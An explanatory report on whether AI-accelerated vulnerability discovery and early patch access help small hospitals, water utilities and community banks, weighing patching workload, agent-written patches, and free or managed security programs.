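Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the partners' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by about two thirds relative to the share for Chinese companies, but the number of exploited flaws didn't change. In Mosk's data, attackers exploited about 6.5 of the flaws that the partners published each month, both before and after the launch, counting attacks within three months of publication. That is 1.7% of 380 flaws a month, but less than 0.9% if the partners publish twice as many.

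The result does show that attackers mostly ignored the additional flaws. This is reassuring for organizations that patch slowly, which might have feared that every new patch would show attackers where to look. But the numbers are small enough that a moderate rise or fall in attacks could have gone unnoticed, and Mosk calls the drop in the share suggestive rather than established.

It is also too early to say whether the project prevented attacks. If it had, one would expect fewer zero-days in the partners' products, but the number stayed at about four a month. Attackers probably prepared most of those before the launch, so any reduction may come later.

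For small operators, the main limitation is that Mosk doesn't observe whether anyone installed the patches. The data end when the software maker ships a fix, and most of the delay at a small hospital or utility comes after that. Every result up to this point would be the same even if the partners' customers had installed none of the additional patches.

The three-month limit on attacks matters for the same reason. At SecurityScorecard's half-life of 334 days, 83% of systems would still lack a patch after 90 days. Attacks on some equipment also start late. The exploited flaws in Mosk's Chinese group are mostly in routers and cameras, and the first evidence of an attack came a median of 175 days after a flaw's publication. The number of the partners' flaws with public attack code also rose by about two thirds, so anyone who wants to attack unpatched systems next year will have public code for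 more flaws.

### The open-source backlog

The companies in Mosk's study mostly have paid security engineers. Much open-source software depends on volunteers, and there the fixes have not kept up.

Anthropic used Mythos and its other models to search open-source projects and keeps a public count of the results. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the figures for May 22 to a security mailing list, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them:

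| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Flaws reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws that had been patched doubled, but the number still unpatched tripled. That number leaves out flaws that hadn't yet been reported to software makers. Outside security firms had confirmed about 6,000 flaws by November, and Anthropic had sent software makers only 1,862 of the findings the firms reviewed. Some of the rest were duplicates or bugs that nobody intends to fix, but others were waiting because Anthropic and the firms didn't have enough people to write the reports.

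The low count in May drew criticism. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found it odd that almost none of the flaws had been patched and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, complained that the public list had shown the same 27 fixed flaws for nearly three weeks.

In May, Anthropic attributed the low number of patches to three things: most of the reports were recent, it was probably missing some patches, and maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. The first explanation is now less convincing, because even if all 629 patches were for flaws that Anthropic had reported by May 22, maintainers would have patched fewer than 40% of those flaws after more than five months. Overload now looks like the main reason, although 3,225 of the reports went out without an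 independent check and some of those may be false alarms.

Anthropic also said that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only the flaws that maintainers have patched, which is also a defect of the mean time to remediate.

Small operators rarely choose open-source components, but they own many products that contain them. One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, which encrypts connections in billions of devices. An attacker could have used the flaw to forge the certificate that proves a website's identity and set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. The maintainers have patched wolfSSL, but devices that contain it still need an update from their manufacturers. Anthropic counts the flaw as patched once the maintainers release their fix, and warns that this doesn't mean the patch is widely installed.

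### Which fixes arrive by themselves

Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. A rural hospital that used Firefox got all 271 fixes in one update, which the browser normally downloads by itself. Staff only had to restart the browser and didn't need to know about the flaws.

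Hosted software requires even less work from the customer. Cloudflare, which runs security and delivery services for websites, found about 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious, and can generally fix them without its customers doing anything. Epic's fixes can reach a small hospital in the same way if another organization hosts the hospital's records system.

With a firewall, by contrast, someone has to install the update. The table sets out where early access and automatic installation coincide.

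| Product | Did its makers have early access? | How a fix normally arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | Google, and Mozilla as a tester | By itself, after a restart |
| Phone that still gets updates | Apple and Google | By itself, or after the owner agrees |
| Windows office computer | Microsoft | By itself, if the operator allows it |
| Hosted records system | Epic | The host installs it |
| Hosted core banking software | No core provider named at launch | The core provider installs it |
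| Server in the operator's building | Microsoft, for Windows servers | Staff or a contractor install it |
| Firewall | Cisco and Palo Alto Networks | Staff or a contractor install it |
| Medical device | No device maker named at launch | The manufacturer adapts the fix, then someone installs it |
| Pump controller | No controller maker named at launch | The integrator installs it on a visit |

Phones can be slower than the table suggests, as the six-month delay for Linux fixes in the *Aftershock* study showed.

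Much of the increase in published flaws came from companies near the top of the table. In Mosk's monthly counts, the 13 companies with early access published about 1,560 more flaws a month between June and September than they had before the launch. Microsoft, Google and Apple account for three quarters of that. Cisco and Palo Alto Networks account for less than 4%, and some of Cisco's flaws are in products other than firewalls. Fortinet, a firewall maker that wasn't a launch partner, went from 16 flaws a month to about 8. (A lower count could mean that its products are getting safer or that fewer people are looking.)

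These are raw counts, so they include flaws the companies would have published without Mythos. Microsoft and Google also make server software that customers have to patch. But the general pattern is good for small operators, because most of the additional fixes are for products that can update themselves.

Early access looks less useful when one considers how attackers get in. Hackers entered the utility in Littleton through a firewall, and the attackers in July 2026 directly targeted exposed controllers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) notes that operators of industrial control systems and medical devices update them on cycles of quarters or years. Finding a flaw a month early makes little difference when the delay is as long as the 232 days that Qualys found for one flaw in Cisco network equipment.

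Early access for software makers therefore probably helps a fair amount in protecting a late patcher's browsers, office computers and hosted systems, though nobody has measured how much. It helps much less with equipment that operators have to patch themselves, which is also the equipment they are slowest to patch. A small hospital with a hosted Epic system may benefit more than a water utility whose main risk is a controller on a cellular modem.

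### More patches also mean more work

Fierce Healthcare reported that Epic's chief security officer, Stirling Martin, told hospital IT teams to keep expecting a "higher-than-usual number of urgent security fixes". Martin presented this as a benefit of the head start, and for a hospital with a hosted system it mostly is. It may be less welcome at a hospital that runs its records on its own server. If that hospital has one maintenance night a month and its supplier adds one urgent fix a month that can't wait, its staff have to take the records offline 24 times a year instead of 12.

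The work of patching increases less than the number of flaws does, because software makers bundle their fixes. Microsoft published about 590 flaws a month between June and September, compared with 100 before the launch, but it releases most patches on one day each month, so an office computer needs one restart either way. Anthropic mentions a Palo Alto Networks release with over five times the usual number of patches, which a customer would also have installed as a single update. But a larger bundle changes more of the program at once, so more could go wrong, and a cautious operator may want to test it for longer.

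Deciding which flaws are urgent also takes time. An IT worker who spent five minutes on each of the 470 additional flaws a month would need 39 hours, or about a week of work. Nobody at a small bank would read all of them, since the bank doesn't own most of the affected products. But reviewing even a tenth of them would take about half a day each month for someone who also has other IT duties.

Risk scores don't help much with this. Many security tools use a public score that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Mosk found that the partners' newer flaws scored as high on average as their earlier ones, even though attackers didn't exploit the additional ones. A bank that patches everything above a certain score might have roughly twice as many urgent patches from these companies as before. A bank that relies on CISA's KEV catalog would have about the same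 number, but it would hear about each flaw only after an attack had begun.

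## What a small operator needs to patch in time

Small operators can now apply for access to AI models to help with this extra work. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, a $1 billion program that began in September 2026, offers training, technical support and cheaper access to the company's cybersecurity models. Water systems and community banks are among the intended users, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*. The money is credit for OpenAI's products, and the company wants customers to use it within six months. Submitting the form, OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, doesn't guarantee access. A town-owned utility may get access more easily, because OpenAI has promised to approve every verified government body for its defensive models at half price.

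Suppose a water utility that serves 3,000 people gets access. More than 81% of community water systems serve fewer than 3,300, according to congressional testimony by Tisdale. The utility has one part-time IT worker, who uses the model to look for flaws and soon has a list of them. To fix them, the utility still needs:

- An inventory. The worker has to know which devices the utility owns, where they are and which software versions they run. Nobody may have written down the cellular modem at the water tower.
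- Source code or a safe test copy. The utility bought its software without the source code, so it can't rewrite the faulty lines. It also has no spare firewall or controller on which to try a patch.
- Authority. The integrator that installed the controls may have the only copy of their program, and the utility may lose its support if anyone else changes them.
- Hours in which to install the patches, some of them at night.

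AWWA's *Cybersecurity a top priority for utilities, report finds* (2025) describes an industry survey in which a quarter of small water systems reported limited ability to put security controls in place. Training can help with part of this, but it doesn't give staff more working hours. The Cyber Readiness Institute, FDD and Microsoft ran a training pilot for water utilities, and *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support* reports that more than 90% of the 57 survey respondents said they understood the basics better.

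### A month of urgent patches

The IT worker is at the utility for about 43 hours a month. If passwords, printers, backups and the billing software take 33 of them, ten are left for patching. The table estimates how long one month's urgent patches would take. The hours are assumptions, not measurements, and a utility with newer equipment would need fewer.

| Job | Hours |
|---|---|
| Read 18 notices about flaws and check which apply, at 10 minutes each | 3 |
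| Repair two office computers on which the automatic update failed | 2 |
| Back up, patch and test the billing server | 3 |
| Patch the firewall after hours and check the connections through it | 2 |
| Drive to two cellular modems and update them | 4 |
| Patch the control-room computer with the integrator on the phone | 4 |
| Total | 18 |

Even without the pump controllers, which only the integrator can update, the work takes 18 hours and the worker has 10.

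### When work arrives faster than anyone can do it

The backlog follows from a simple sum:

backlog = starting backlog + (hours of work arriving each month − hours available) × months

Here the backlog grows by eight hours a month. After a year it reaches 96 hours, which would take the worker nearly ten months to clear even if no new flaws appeared. It will grow without limit as long as more work arrives than the worker can do.

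If patches come out 30 days sooner, the worker has one more month, and so ten more hours, to install them before the public gets the AI model. A backlog that grows by eight hours a month uses up those ten hours in under six weeks. Earlier patches still help if the worker spends the extra time on the right systems, but they can't close a permanent gap between the patching work that arrives each month and the hours available to do it.

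In practice, software makers bundle their fixes, so a worker who skips a month still has only one update to install on each system. A worker with ten hours a month for updates needs nearly eight weeks to finish an 18-hour round. Each system therefore waits longer for its patches, but the wait doesn't keep growing. The backlog of tasks that can't be combined, such as reading notices or changing settings on each device, can still grow without limit.

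The number of notices is rising. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at the US standards agency NIST and two universities, counted 4,302 newly published flaws in January 2026 and 16,949 in October. Most of these flaws are in products that a small utility doesn't own.

Faghani calculates how much faster flaws can arrive before an organization falls behind. The limit is the organization's capacity to fix flaws divided by its current workload. If the utility had eight hours of urgent patches a month before the new AI models, and ten hours to install them, the limit would be 10/8, or 1.25. An increase of more than 25% would start a permanent backlog.

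Faghani also simulated a network of 260 systems for 70 time steps, with AI speeding up the discovery of flaws eightfold. In the version with a few central systems connected to many others, doubling the capacity to fix flaws left an average of 0.33 unfixed flaws per system, while weakening the connections between systems by 60% left 0.88. A score for compromised systems, weighted by their importance, was 0.66 with doubled capacity, 0.83 with weaker connections and 0.62 with both.

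The simulation uses only synthetic data, and Faghani presents the results as a check on how the model behaves, not as estimates of real risk. The paper's summary says that separating systems can do more than faster fixing in such networks, but in these results doubling capacity did better than separation on every measure. A utility with 20 devices also looks very different from the simulated network.

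Stucke (2026), in *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem*, studied public lists of reported problems at open-source projects and found evidence of overloaded queues at organizations that write software. About 94% of new items at Apache and nearly all at Mozilla joined queues in which work was arriving at least as fast as people finished it. Items in those queues took about three times as long as items in shrinking ones. Many of the items were ordinary bugs, and none concerned installation at an operator, so the study is only indirect evidence about utilities and hospitals.

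The increase might not last. Faghani distinguishes between a temporary surge, while AI finds flaws that have been in old code for years, and the steady arrival of flaws in new code. If the surge passes, the utility might catch up. Lbath and colleagues found no sign by October that it was passing. Among flaws whose age they could determine, severe ones at least ten years old were appearing 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025.

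### Automatic updates and ranking

Automatic updates save the most labour for office computers, but they can still take weeks to reach many machines. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 8.4 million vulnerable machines in which silent updates, which need no action from the user, reached half of the machines in 27 days, compared with 41 days for manual updates. If a constant share of the unpatched machines is patched each day, silent updates would cover 40% of machines and manual updates 29% by the time a model is released 20 days after the patch. Machines that stay switched off, or that nobody restarts, probably explain much of the remaining delay.

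Automatic updates can also cause failures. In another study cited in the review, software projects accepted 65% of automated security updates to their components, and 3% of the updates broke the build, meaning the program could no longer be assembled. An operator's failure rate could be quite different, but a firewall with a 3% chance of failing at each monthly update would have about a 31% chance of failing at least once in a year. A utility with a spare firewall could accept that risk more easily than one without.

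A worker who installs patches by hand and ranks them by known exploitation would start with the flaws in CISA's KEV catalog. Attackers use about 1% of flaws within three months of publication. If each of the utility's 18 monthly notices covers one typical flaw, then in about five months out of six, attackers will use none of that month's flaws within three months of publication. The worker could check the catalog in minutes and read the other notices later.

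CISA can add flaws to its catalog quickly. Lbath and colleagues found that, of the flaws CISA listed within 90 days of publication, half were listed within two to five days, and 24% to 30% were listed on or before the day of publication. Even a fast listing follows an attack, so flaws in firewalls may deserve priority before CISA lists them.

Ranking changes the order of the work but not the amount. Stucke replayed the Apache and Mozilla queues with the most severe items first and the same number of people. Critical items would have spent 227 fewer days in Apache's queue and 59 fewer in Mozilla's, while less severe items would have waited longer. Stucke also estimated that reserving a quarter of Apache's capacity for critical work would cut the average time for critical items from the observed 265 days to about 138. For the utility's IT worker, a quarter of capacity is two and a half hours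 a month, which is enough to patch the firewall but not the control-room computer.

### Protecting systems without a patch

Isolating a device means limiting which computers can connect to it. The utility could set its modems to refuse connections from the internet and let only the control-room computer reach the pump controllers. This takes more work at the start than patching, but much less each month, which suits an operator with little staff time.

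The Center for Internet Security's *Mythos AI* argues that good settings, separated networks and other layers of defence will stop or limit most realistic attacks even before a patch exists. It gives no figures for this claim, and the organization publishes security standards that recommend these measures. Lbath and colleagues rate the evidence for isolating unpatchable systems as weak because they found official advice but no measured outcome. Still, isolating the exposed controllers would have blocked the attacks of July 2026.

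The evidence for switching off unused functions is better. In a study cited by Lbath and colleagues, removing unneeded parts of an operating system's core eliminated 50% to 85% of the code that an attacker could try to exploit. A utility can't rebuild an operating system, but its worker can turn off a firewall's remote login page.

A blocking rule stops traffic that looks like a known attack before it reaches an unpatched system. In October 2026, PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, turned out to have critical flaws. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how Cloudflare, Wiz (a security company) and others helped prepare protections before the flaws became public. The early start was useful because, according to Lbath and colleagues, attackers were already trying to exploit a PHP flaw before the agreed period of secrecy ended. A website that already sends its traffic through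 a filtering service can get a blocking rule without its owner doing anything.

Lbath and colleagues graded 15 defences but didn't include blocking rules, so the effect of these rules is hard to quantify. A rule can miss a slightly altered attack, and it can't stop traffic that bypasses the filter. On industrial controllers, an attacker changing a controller's address may send the same command that an integrator would. A rule can block all such changes from outside, but it can't tell malicious changes from legitimate ones.

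### Hosted software and new equipment

Moving the billing system to a supplier's servers would save the worker three hours a month, but the move would take time and the utility would have to pay for the service every year.

Once a maker stops issuing patches for a device, the only way to get patches again is to replace it. Suppose a new pump controller costs $10,000, including the integrator's work. A utility with $180,000 in annual revenue would spend almost 6% of it on that one device. The new controller will need patches too, and if nobody sets a password on it, it could be as easy to attack as the old one.

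| Tool | Pump controllers and other OT | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic updates | Rarely suitable, since a failed update can stop a pump | Rarely suitable, since the maker has to check each patch |
| Ranking by known exploitation | Useful, but misses attacks that need no flaw | Useful once the maker has a patch |
| Isolation | Usually the best first step | Good, unless the device has to send alarms or readings |
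| Blocking rules | Can stop remote programming from outside | Possible, but a mistaken block could delay patient data |
| Hosted software | Not for the controller itself | Not for the device, but possible for the server that stores its data |
| Replacement | Needed eventually when support ends | Needed eventually when support ends |

### AI agents that write and test patches

An AI agent is a model that can carry out a task in many steps, using other programs. By October 2025, according to Lbath and colleagues, open-source projects had accepted 72 security fixes from CodeMender, a Google agent. Maintainers of the Linux core also accepted every fix that another agent, PortGPT, had adapted for older versions. Adapting fixes this way could help makers support old equipment for longer.

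Tests that look only at whether a crash stops can overstate how good such patches are. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, gave 11 agents 213 flaws in real programs, along with an input that made each program crash. They then checked the agents' patches in three increasingly strict ways:

1. With the original input, the best three agents stopped the crash more than 97% of the time.
2. With other inputs that trigger the same flaw, they succeeded 75% to 82% of the time.
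3. When the program also had to keep working properly on normal inputs, they solved about half of the tasks.

There were 67 tasks that no agent solved. An example from an earlier benchmark shows how a patch can pass the first check and fail the others. A program that runs Ruby code packed a command's arguments incorrectly and crashed when it later tried to read them. The agent added a check where the crash occurred. This stopped the crash but left the packing wrong, so the program could silently produce a wrong answer, which in a pump controller could be worse than a crash.

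Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause lies away from the point of the crash, so agents probably do better on a typical flaw. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* reports better results from a campaign in which AI agents wrote all the patches for flaws in the company's systems, and engineers had to undo only 0.53% of the fixes. But people undo a fix only when they notice a problem, so this figure could exclude silent errors like the one in the Ruby example.

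AI can also help check patches. Lbath and colleagues cite a test in which a model and a careful human reader agreed about a patch 85% of the time. Disagreement in about one case in seven is too much for a hospital to rely on the model alone.

### Installing patches, and what happens when one fails

There is much less evidence on agents that install patches than on those that write them. *Past, Present, and Future of Bug Tracking in the Generative AI Era* (2025) predicts that people and machines will continue to share the work of installation, on the grounds that an organization can't hand responsibility for a failed update to an agent. OpenAI's engineers found that some patches they had accepted into the code had not reached all the machines that needed them. None of these sources includes measurements of an agent installing patches at a small hospital, utility or bank.

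Restoring a billing server from a backup after a failed update may take an evening, if the backup works. If a pump controller fails to restart, someone has to drive to the pump, which an AI agent can't do.

A patch can also install correctly without fully removing the flaw. In an earlier study of 4,080 security fixes, which Lbath and colleagues cite, about 7% did not remove the flaw completely. An operator therefore needs to check for later patches after installing the first. Lbath and colleagues also advise operators to measure how long their patches take to install, which would show the IT worker where the ten hours help most.

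### Can automation replace the missing staff?

The optimistic case is that small operators lack labour and AI is making it cheap. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argues that companies can make the internet safer than it has ever been if they act quickly, improve their basic security and give their teams AI. Help Net Security reports that an agent found 13 security problems on Brockman's personal website in about 15 minutes and spent another hour addressing them. A small operator might have had to pay a specialist for days of the same work.

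Brockman owns that website, however, so he can change it without asking anyone, and an outage wouldn't interrupt anyone's water supply. OpenAI's company-wide campaign needed more than 250 people, even though agents wrote the patches. Those people had to list the company's systems, find out who was responsible for each one and build safe copies for testing. The small utility lacks such a list, assigned responsibilities and test copies, among other things. Murphy and Stone argue that many organizations with old systems and procedures will find them costly to fix, and that AI doesn't readily solve the problem.

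Spare labour is also hard to move to where it is needed. Stucke calculated what would happen at five software organizations if teams with overlapping expertise could lend each other up to a quarter of their capacity. The share of critical work that teams could handle rose by 85 percentage points in one organization and not at all in another. The utility's water operator and IT worker lack this overlap, so neither can take over the other's tasks, such as managing the firewall or reprogramming the pump.

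By a rough estimate, an agent might save five of the 18 hours listed: two and a half hours of reading notices, an hour of repairs to office computers, and an hour and a half of testing the billing server and firewall. That still leaves 13 hours of work for someone who has ten. The drive to the modems would take as long as before, and the integrator would still have to be on the phone.

Two other changes could close the gap. Moving the billing system to a host would save another two hours. If the modems block connections from the internet, the worker could update them every second month, which would save two more hours on average. The total would then be nine hours, just within the ten available.

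But someone has to make these changes first. If the inventory takes 20 hours, the billing move 30 and the modems 10, the worker would have to give up six months of patching, unless the utility pays an outside firm. By then, the six months in which OpenAI wants customers to use its credits would be over.

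## Managed and shared security services

A utility whose IT worker has 10 hours a month to do 18 hours of patching can pay an outside firm to do some of the work, or join one of the free programs that began in 2026. But their services differ, and some don't get a patch installed any sooner.

### What each service does to the delay

Suppose 60 days pass before anyone at a water utility notices a firewall patch, another 90 before the IT worker has time for it, and 10 more before a night when the firewall can be off. The total delay is 160 days.

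With external scanning, a firm or agency scans the utility's systems from outside and sends it a list of the flaws found. If the scans are weekly, the worker learns about the missing patch after about four days instead of 60, but still has to find time to install it.

Monitoring and response, which the industry calls managed detection and response (MDR), leaves the patching delay at 160 days because it doesn't fix the flaws themselves. The firm puts software on the operator's computers, and its analysts watch day and night for signs of a break-in. They may also cut an infected computer off from the network. The service can greatly limit the damage from an unpatched flaw, and it might have exposed the hackers in Littleton long before the FBI called.

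Monitoring also misses some equipment. The Center for Internet Security's *Multiply Endpoint Security's Force at Your Public Utility* describes a service that works on endpoints, meaning ordinary computers and servers. Pump controllers generally can't run endpoint software, so monitoring a utility's office computers would probably not have revealed the attacks of July 2026.

A shared security officer is one experienced specialist who works for several operators. If the specialist costs $200,000 a year and ten community banks share the bill, each pays $20,000 and gets about half a day a week. That $20,000 is about 0.7% of a typical year's profit for a bank the size of the one in Lincoln County. The officer can move the firewall to the top of the list and ask the bank's suppliers for proof that they have patched their own systems.

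Some firms install patches themselves, using their own logins to the operator's systems. If a firm installs all outstanding patches once a month, the average wait for a patch is 15 days.

| Service | What it shortens | Delay in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and response | The time until someone notices a break-in | 160 days |
| External scanning | The time until the operator learns of the flaw | 104 days |
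| Shared security officer | The time the patch waits for attention (here from 90 days to 30) | 100 days |
| Monthly patch installation | All three waits | 15 days on average |

The last row matters most for a pre-release window. If a software maker ships a patch on day 10 of a 30-day window, a firm with monthly maintenance dates spread evenly over its clients will have patched 67% of them by the release. Utilities with a patching half-life of 270 days would have patched 5%.

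An operator has to read its contract to know whether its managed security service includes patching. Providers typically patch flaws as well as watch for attacks, according to The Record's *Cyber volunteer effort for small water utilities announces new MSSP effort*, but the new effort described in the article was to start with detection and monitoring only.

### Free help for water utilities

That effort comes from DEF CON Franklin, an offshoot of the DEF CON hacker conference. In late 2024 it began sending volunteers to help small utilities map their networks and put basic security in place. It recruited 450 experts and paired many with utilities in seven states, according to The Record's *Water utilities group partners with DEF CON offshoot for Water Watch Center*. The work went well, but the group found it hard to extend to tens of thousands of utilities.

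In August 2026, DEF CON Franklin and the National Rural Water Association (NRWA) opened the Water Watch Center. DEF CON Franklin pays five security firms to monitor water utilities that serve fewer than 10,000 people, and the utilities pay nothing. Channel Dive, a trade publication, reports that the first money came from Craig Newmark, the founder of Craigslist, and that the group was waiting to hear about two large grants.

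If a firm's software detects an attack or a flaw, the firm alerts the utility and sends a report. The utility can then fix the problem itself or ask for a volunteer. Defendify (2026), one of the five firms, describes a package that combines monitoring and response with staff training, vulnerability assessments and written policies. An assessment may well find a missing patch, but the utility or a volunteer still has to install it.

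Volunteers could manage that at the present scale. If 100 utilities each needed four hours of help a month, 450 volunteers would each have to give less than an hour. But the group wants to reach "tens of thousands" of utilities, and at 10,000, the same 450 volunteers would each have to give 89 hours a month.

Reports on how many utilities have joined are less clear than their headlines suggest. Teale (2026), in *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*, says more than 100 systems had contacted the center by late November. Industrial Cyber Brief's *Nearly 100 small water utilities seek free cybersecurity monitoring* (2026) also counts contacts, and adds that the first systems were already under round-the-clock monitoring. MATR's *Free Cybersecurity Support Now Available for Rural Water Utilities* (2026) combines utilities that had expressed interest with those already getting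 help. The number being monitored is therefore probably well below 100, and even 100 would be about 0.2% of the small systems the center hopes to serve.

The White House has its own program in Texas, Project Watershed 250, which began on August 31, 2026, and runs for six months. *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems* (Sabin, 2026) lists 13 companies that provide their services free, including Microsoft, Google, Dragos and Forescout. Texas Cyber Command, a state agency, runs the program, with the EPA and CISA as federal partners.

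Starks (2026) reports in *‘Watershed 250’ test program in Texas looks to private sector* that the services include mock attacks, more secure settings and AI tools. In *Texas to Lead Project Watershed 250 Cybersecurity Pilot* (2026), Texas Cyber Command also promises "hands-on remediation support". This is the closest thing to patch installation that water utilities are offered, though the agency doesn't say whether it includes installing patches on controllers.

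The agency set no public target for the number of participants. Texas has more than 7,400 public water systems, and reaching all of them in six months would require each of the 13 companies to take on about 22 new utilities every week. The program is better understood as a test, and Sabin reports that its lessons will inform any expansion to other states.

On October 20, Dragos, the consulting firm Accenture and the training organization SANS Institute announced the Community Cyber Resilience Foundation. They are contributing $10 million, and the first phase will accept up to 500 utilities. According to Greig, Dragos supplies software that lists the devices on a utility's network and suggests ways to deal with their flaws. Accenture sets up and supports the software, and SANS trains the staff. Participants can stay for as long as they like, and no government is involved.

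The foundation accepts water, wastewater, electric and gas utilities with annual revenue of up to $100 million, which covers 97% of utilities. A town water utility with 300 customers and revenue of $180,000 could therefore compete for a place against utilities with more than 500 times its revenue.

### Rural hospitals in South Carolina

Project Lifeline 250 applies the Texas approach to hospitals. The White House and the health department launched the six-month pilot in South Carolina on October 26, 2026. *National cyber director rolls out latest pilot in South Carolina* (Starks, 2026) lists seven companies that provide free services, including Cisco and Microsoft.

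Under the program, the companies help defend hospital networks, supply backup devices so that a hospital can keep giving critical care after an attack, and identify and replace risky old devices. Replacement could help with unsupported devices, which no patching service can fix. The benefit depends on how many devices the companies replace, and medical equipment is expensive.

A hospital in Newberry is participating in a free federal cybersecurity pilot program (Greenville Business Magazine, *Newberry Hospital Chosen for Free Federal Cybersecurity Pilot Program*, 2026). The program's partners will also evaluate the tools for use nationwide (Muoio, *South Carolina's rural hospitals receive free cyber support under pilot program*, 2026).

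### Scanning and warnings from public bodies

CISA's free scanning is older and much larger than any of these programs, and it is open to all three kinds of operator. It suits operators with few staff because they only have to sign up and read the results, but CISA doesn't install patches for them.

Information-sharing centers collect warnings about attacks and flaws and pass them to their members. WaterISAC (2026), which serves the water sector, is offering 12 months of free membership to National Rural Water Association (NRWA) utilities that serve fewer than 10,000 people and apply by December 31, 2026. Town-owned utilities and county hospitals can also join the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which serves state and local government organizations. Its federal funding ended on September 30, 2025, and the Center for Internet Security, which runs it, then began charging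 for membership.

Security warnings help only if somebody can act on them. Jake Braun, who co-founded DEF CON Franklin, described to Channel Dive a utility with two employees, one of whom also ran the town's Fourth of July parade. Braun said the group could send alerts all day, but "there's nobody to go do anything with it."

| Program | Who provides the money or services | Who can join | Reported size |
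|---|---|---|---|
| Water Watch Center | Craig Newmark and grants | Water utilities serving under 10,000 people | About 100 inquiries from 26 states |
| Project Watershed 250 | Technology companies | Texas water utilities | No target at launch |
| Project Lifeline 250 | Technology companies | Rural hospitals in South Carolina | One hospital named at launch |
| Community Cyber Resilience Foundation | Accenture, Dragos and SANS | Utilities with revenue under $100 million | Up to 500 in the first phase |
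| CISA scanning | Federal government | Critical infrastructure organizations | 7,791 by August 2024 |

### What national coverage would cost

The foundation's $10 million comes to $20,000 for each of 500 utilities. About 45,000 community water systems serve fewer than 10,000 people, and giving each of them the same amount would cost $900 million. For the town with 300 customers, $20,000 is a ninth of a year's revenue and equals $67 per customer.

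The $900 million is a rough guide, partly because it has no time period. If $20,000 pays for five years of service, the national cost is $180 million a year, but if it pays for one year, the cost is $900 million a year. The three organizations may also be counting their software at its normal price, although another copy costs Dragos very little to supply.

Labor doesn't get cheaper in the same way. Braun said connecting utilities to the monitoring service had turned out to be one of the most expensive parts of the work, even with volunteers doing it. A tiny utility with one pump needs less equipment than the average member of the foundation, but a technician may have to drive three hours to reach it.

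The estimate also leaves out most of the patching. If every small utility needed eight more hours of technician work a month, like the one with the part-time IT worker, filling the gap at $100 an hour would cost $9,600 a year per utility, or $432 million a year in total. A technician who spends a quarter of a 160-hour month driving has 120 hours left, so the country would need about 3,000 technicians to do the 360,000 hours of work each month. Replacing one $10,000 controller at each utility would add a one-time cost of $450 million.

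Donors are unlikely to cover sums like these. Braun told Channel Dive that the Water Watch Center had enough money for its current work, but that the federal government would eventually have to pay. Congress already funds help for rural water systems through a Farm Bill contract with NRWA, and Braun wants it to increase that funding.

### Does joining a service speed up repairs?

The best evidence is still that repair times for critical KEV flaws halved among members of CISA's scanning service, though those members had volunteered and many had joined only recently.

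Self-selection can easily produce an effect of this size in a comparison of members with non-members. Suppose flaws have a half-life of 150 days at careful utilities and 300 days at others, and only the careful utilities sign up. Members would then fix their flaws twice as fast as non-members even if the scan reports had no effect. Comparing each member with its own past avoids this problem, but a member may have joined because it had just hired an IT worker, who would have sped up patching anyway.

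Scanning alone isn't enough, because many hospitals scan regularly but have no documented plan for dealing with the results. Scanning probably speeds up fixes where somebody has the time and authority to make them, but helps much less at a utility with two employees.

The new programs can't take everyone at once, so choosing who starts first at random could settle much of this. Suppose 500 utilities apply, and a program picks 250 at random to start now and the other 250 to start in six months. Researchers could follow both groups with outside scans from the first day. With a half-life of 270 days, the waiting utilities would fix 37% of their flaws in six months. If the service cuts the half-life to 135 days, members would fix 60%. With one flaw at each utility, members would make about 151 repairs and the waiting utilities 93, a difference far too large to be explained by chance.

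The organizers seem interested in comparisons. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that the Texas program would "find out what works," and Braun wants to compare the five firms' different services. Neither has described comparing enrolled utilities with those waiting to join. Without that comparison, a program that enrolls the most eager utilities first will probably look more effective than it is.

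### The risk of sharing one provider

A firm that can install patches at 400 utilities can also damage systems at all of them, either because criminals exploit its tools or because it sends out a faulty update. In July 2021, criminals used flaws in Kaseya's remote-management software to send ransomware through dozens of service firms to as many as 1,500 businesses, by Kaseya's estimate. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft.

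A provider can reduce the danger of a bad patch by installing it at a few clients first. If the patch breaks one firewall in ten, a test at 20 clients has an 88% chance of revealing the problem before the other 380 get it. If it breaks three in a hundred, the chance is only 46%, but far fewer clients would then lose their firewalls. A day or two of testing is worthwhile when the alternative is a delay of months.

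Break-ins are harder to guard against because the firm needs powerful logins to do its job. It can use separate logins for each client and keep controllers out of reach of its ordinary tools. Read-only monitoring is safer in this respect, but it doesn't let the firm install patches.

A client that relies on one firm may also not notice when the firm fails to do its work. Littleton had paid a provider that left a firewall patch unfinished. CISA's scanning could be a cheap check on such firms, since it is independent of them and covers the internet-facing equipment that attackers reach first.

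### When free help ends, or nobody asks for it

Starks reports that the White House hasn't said what will happen when its two six-month programs end. WaterISAC's free memberships last a year. A utility that comes to rely on free monitoring may face a bill it can't pay when the free period ends, and monitoring protects it only while the contract lasts.

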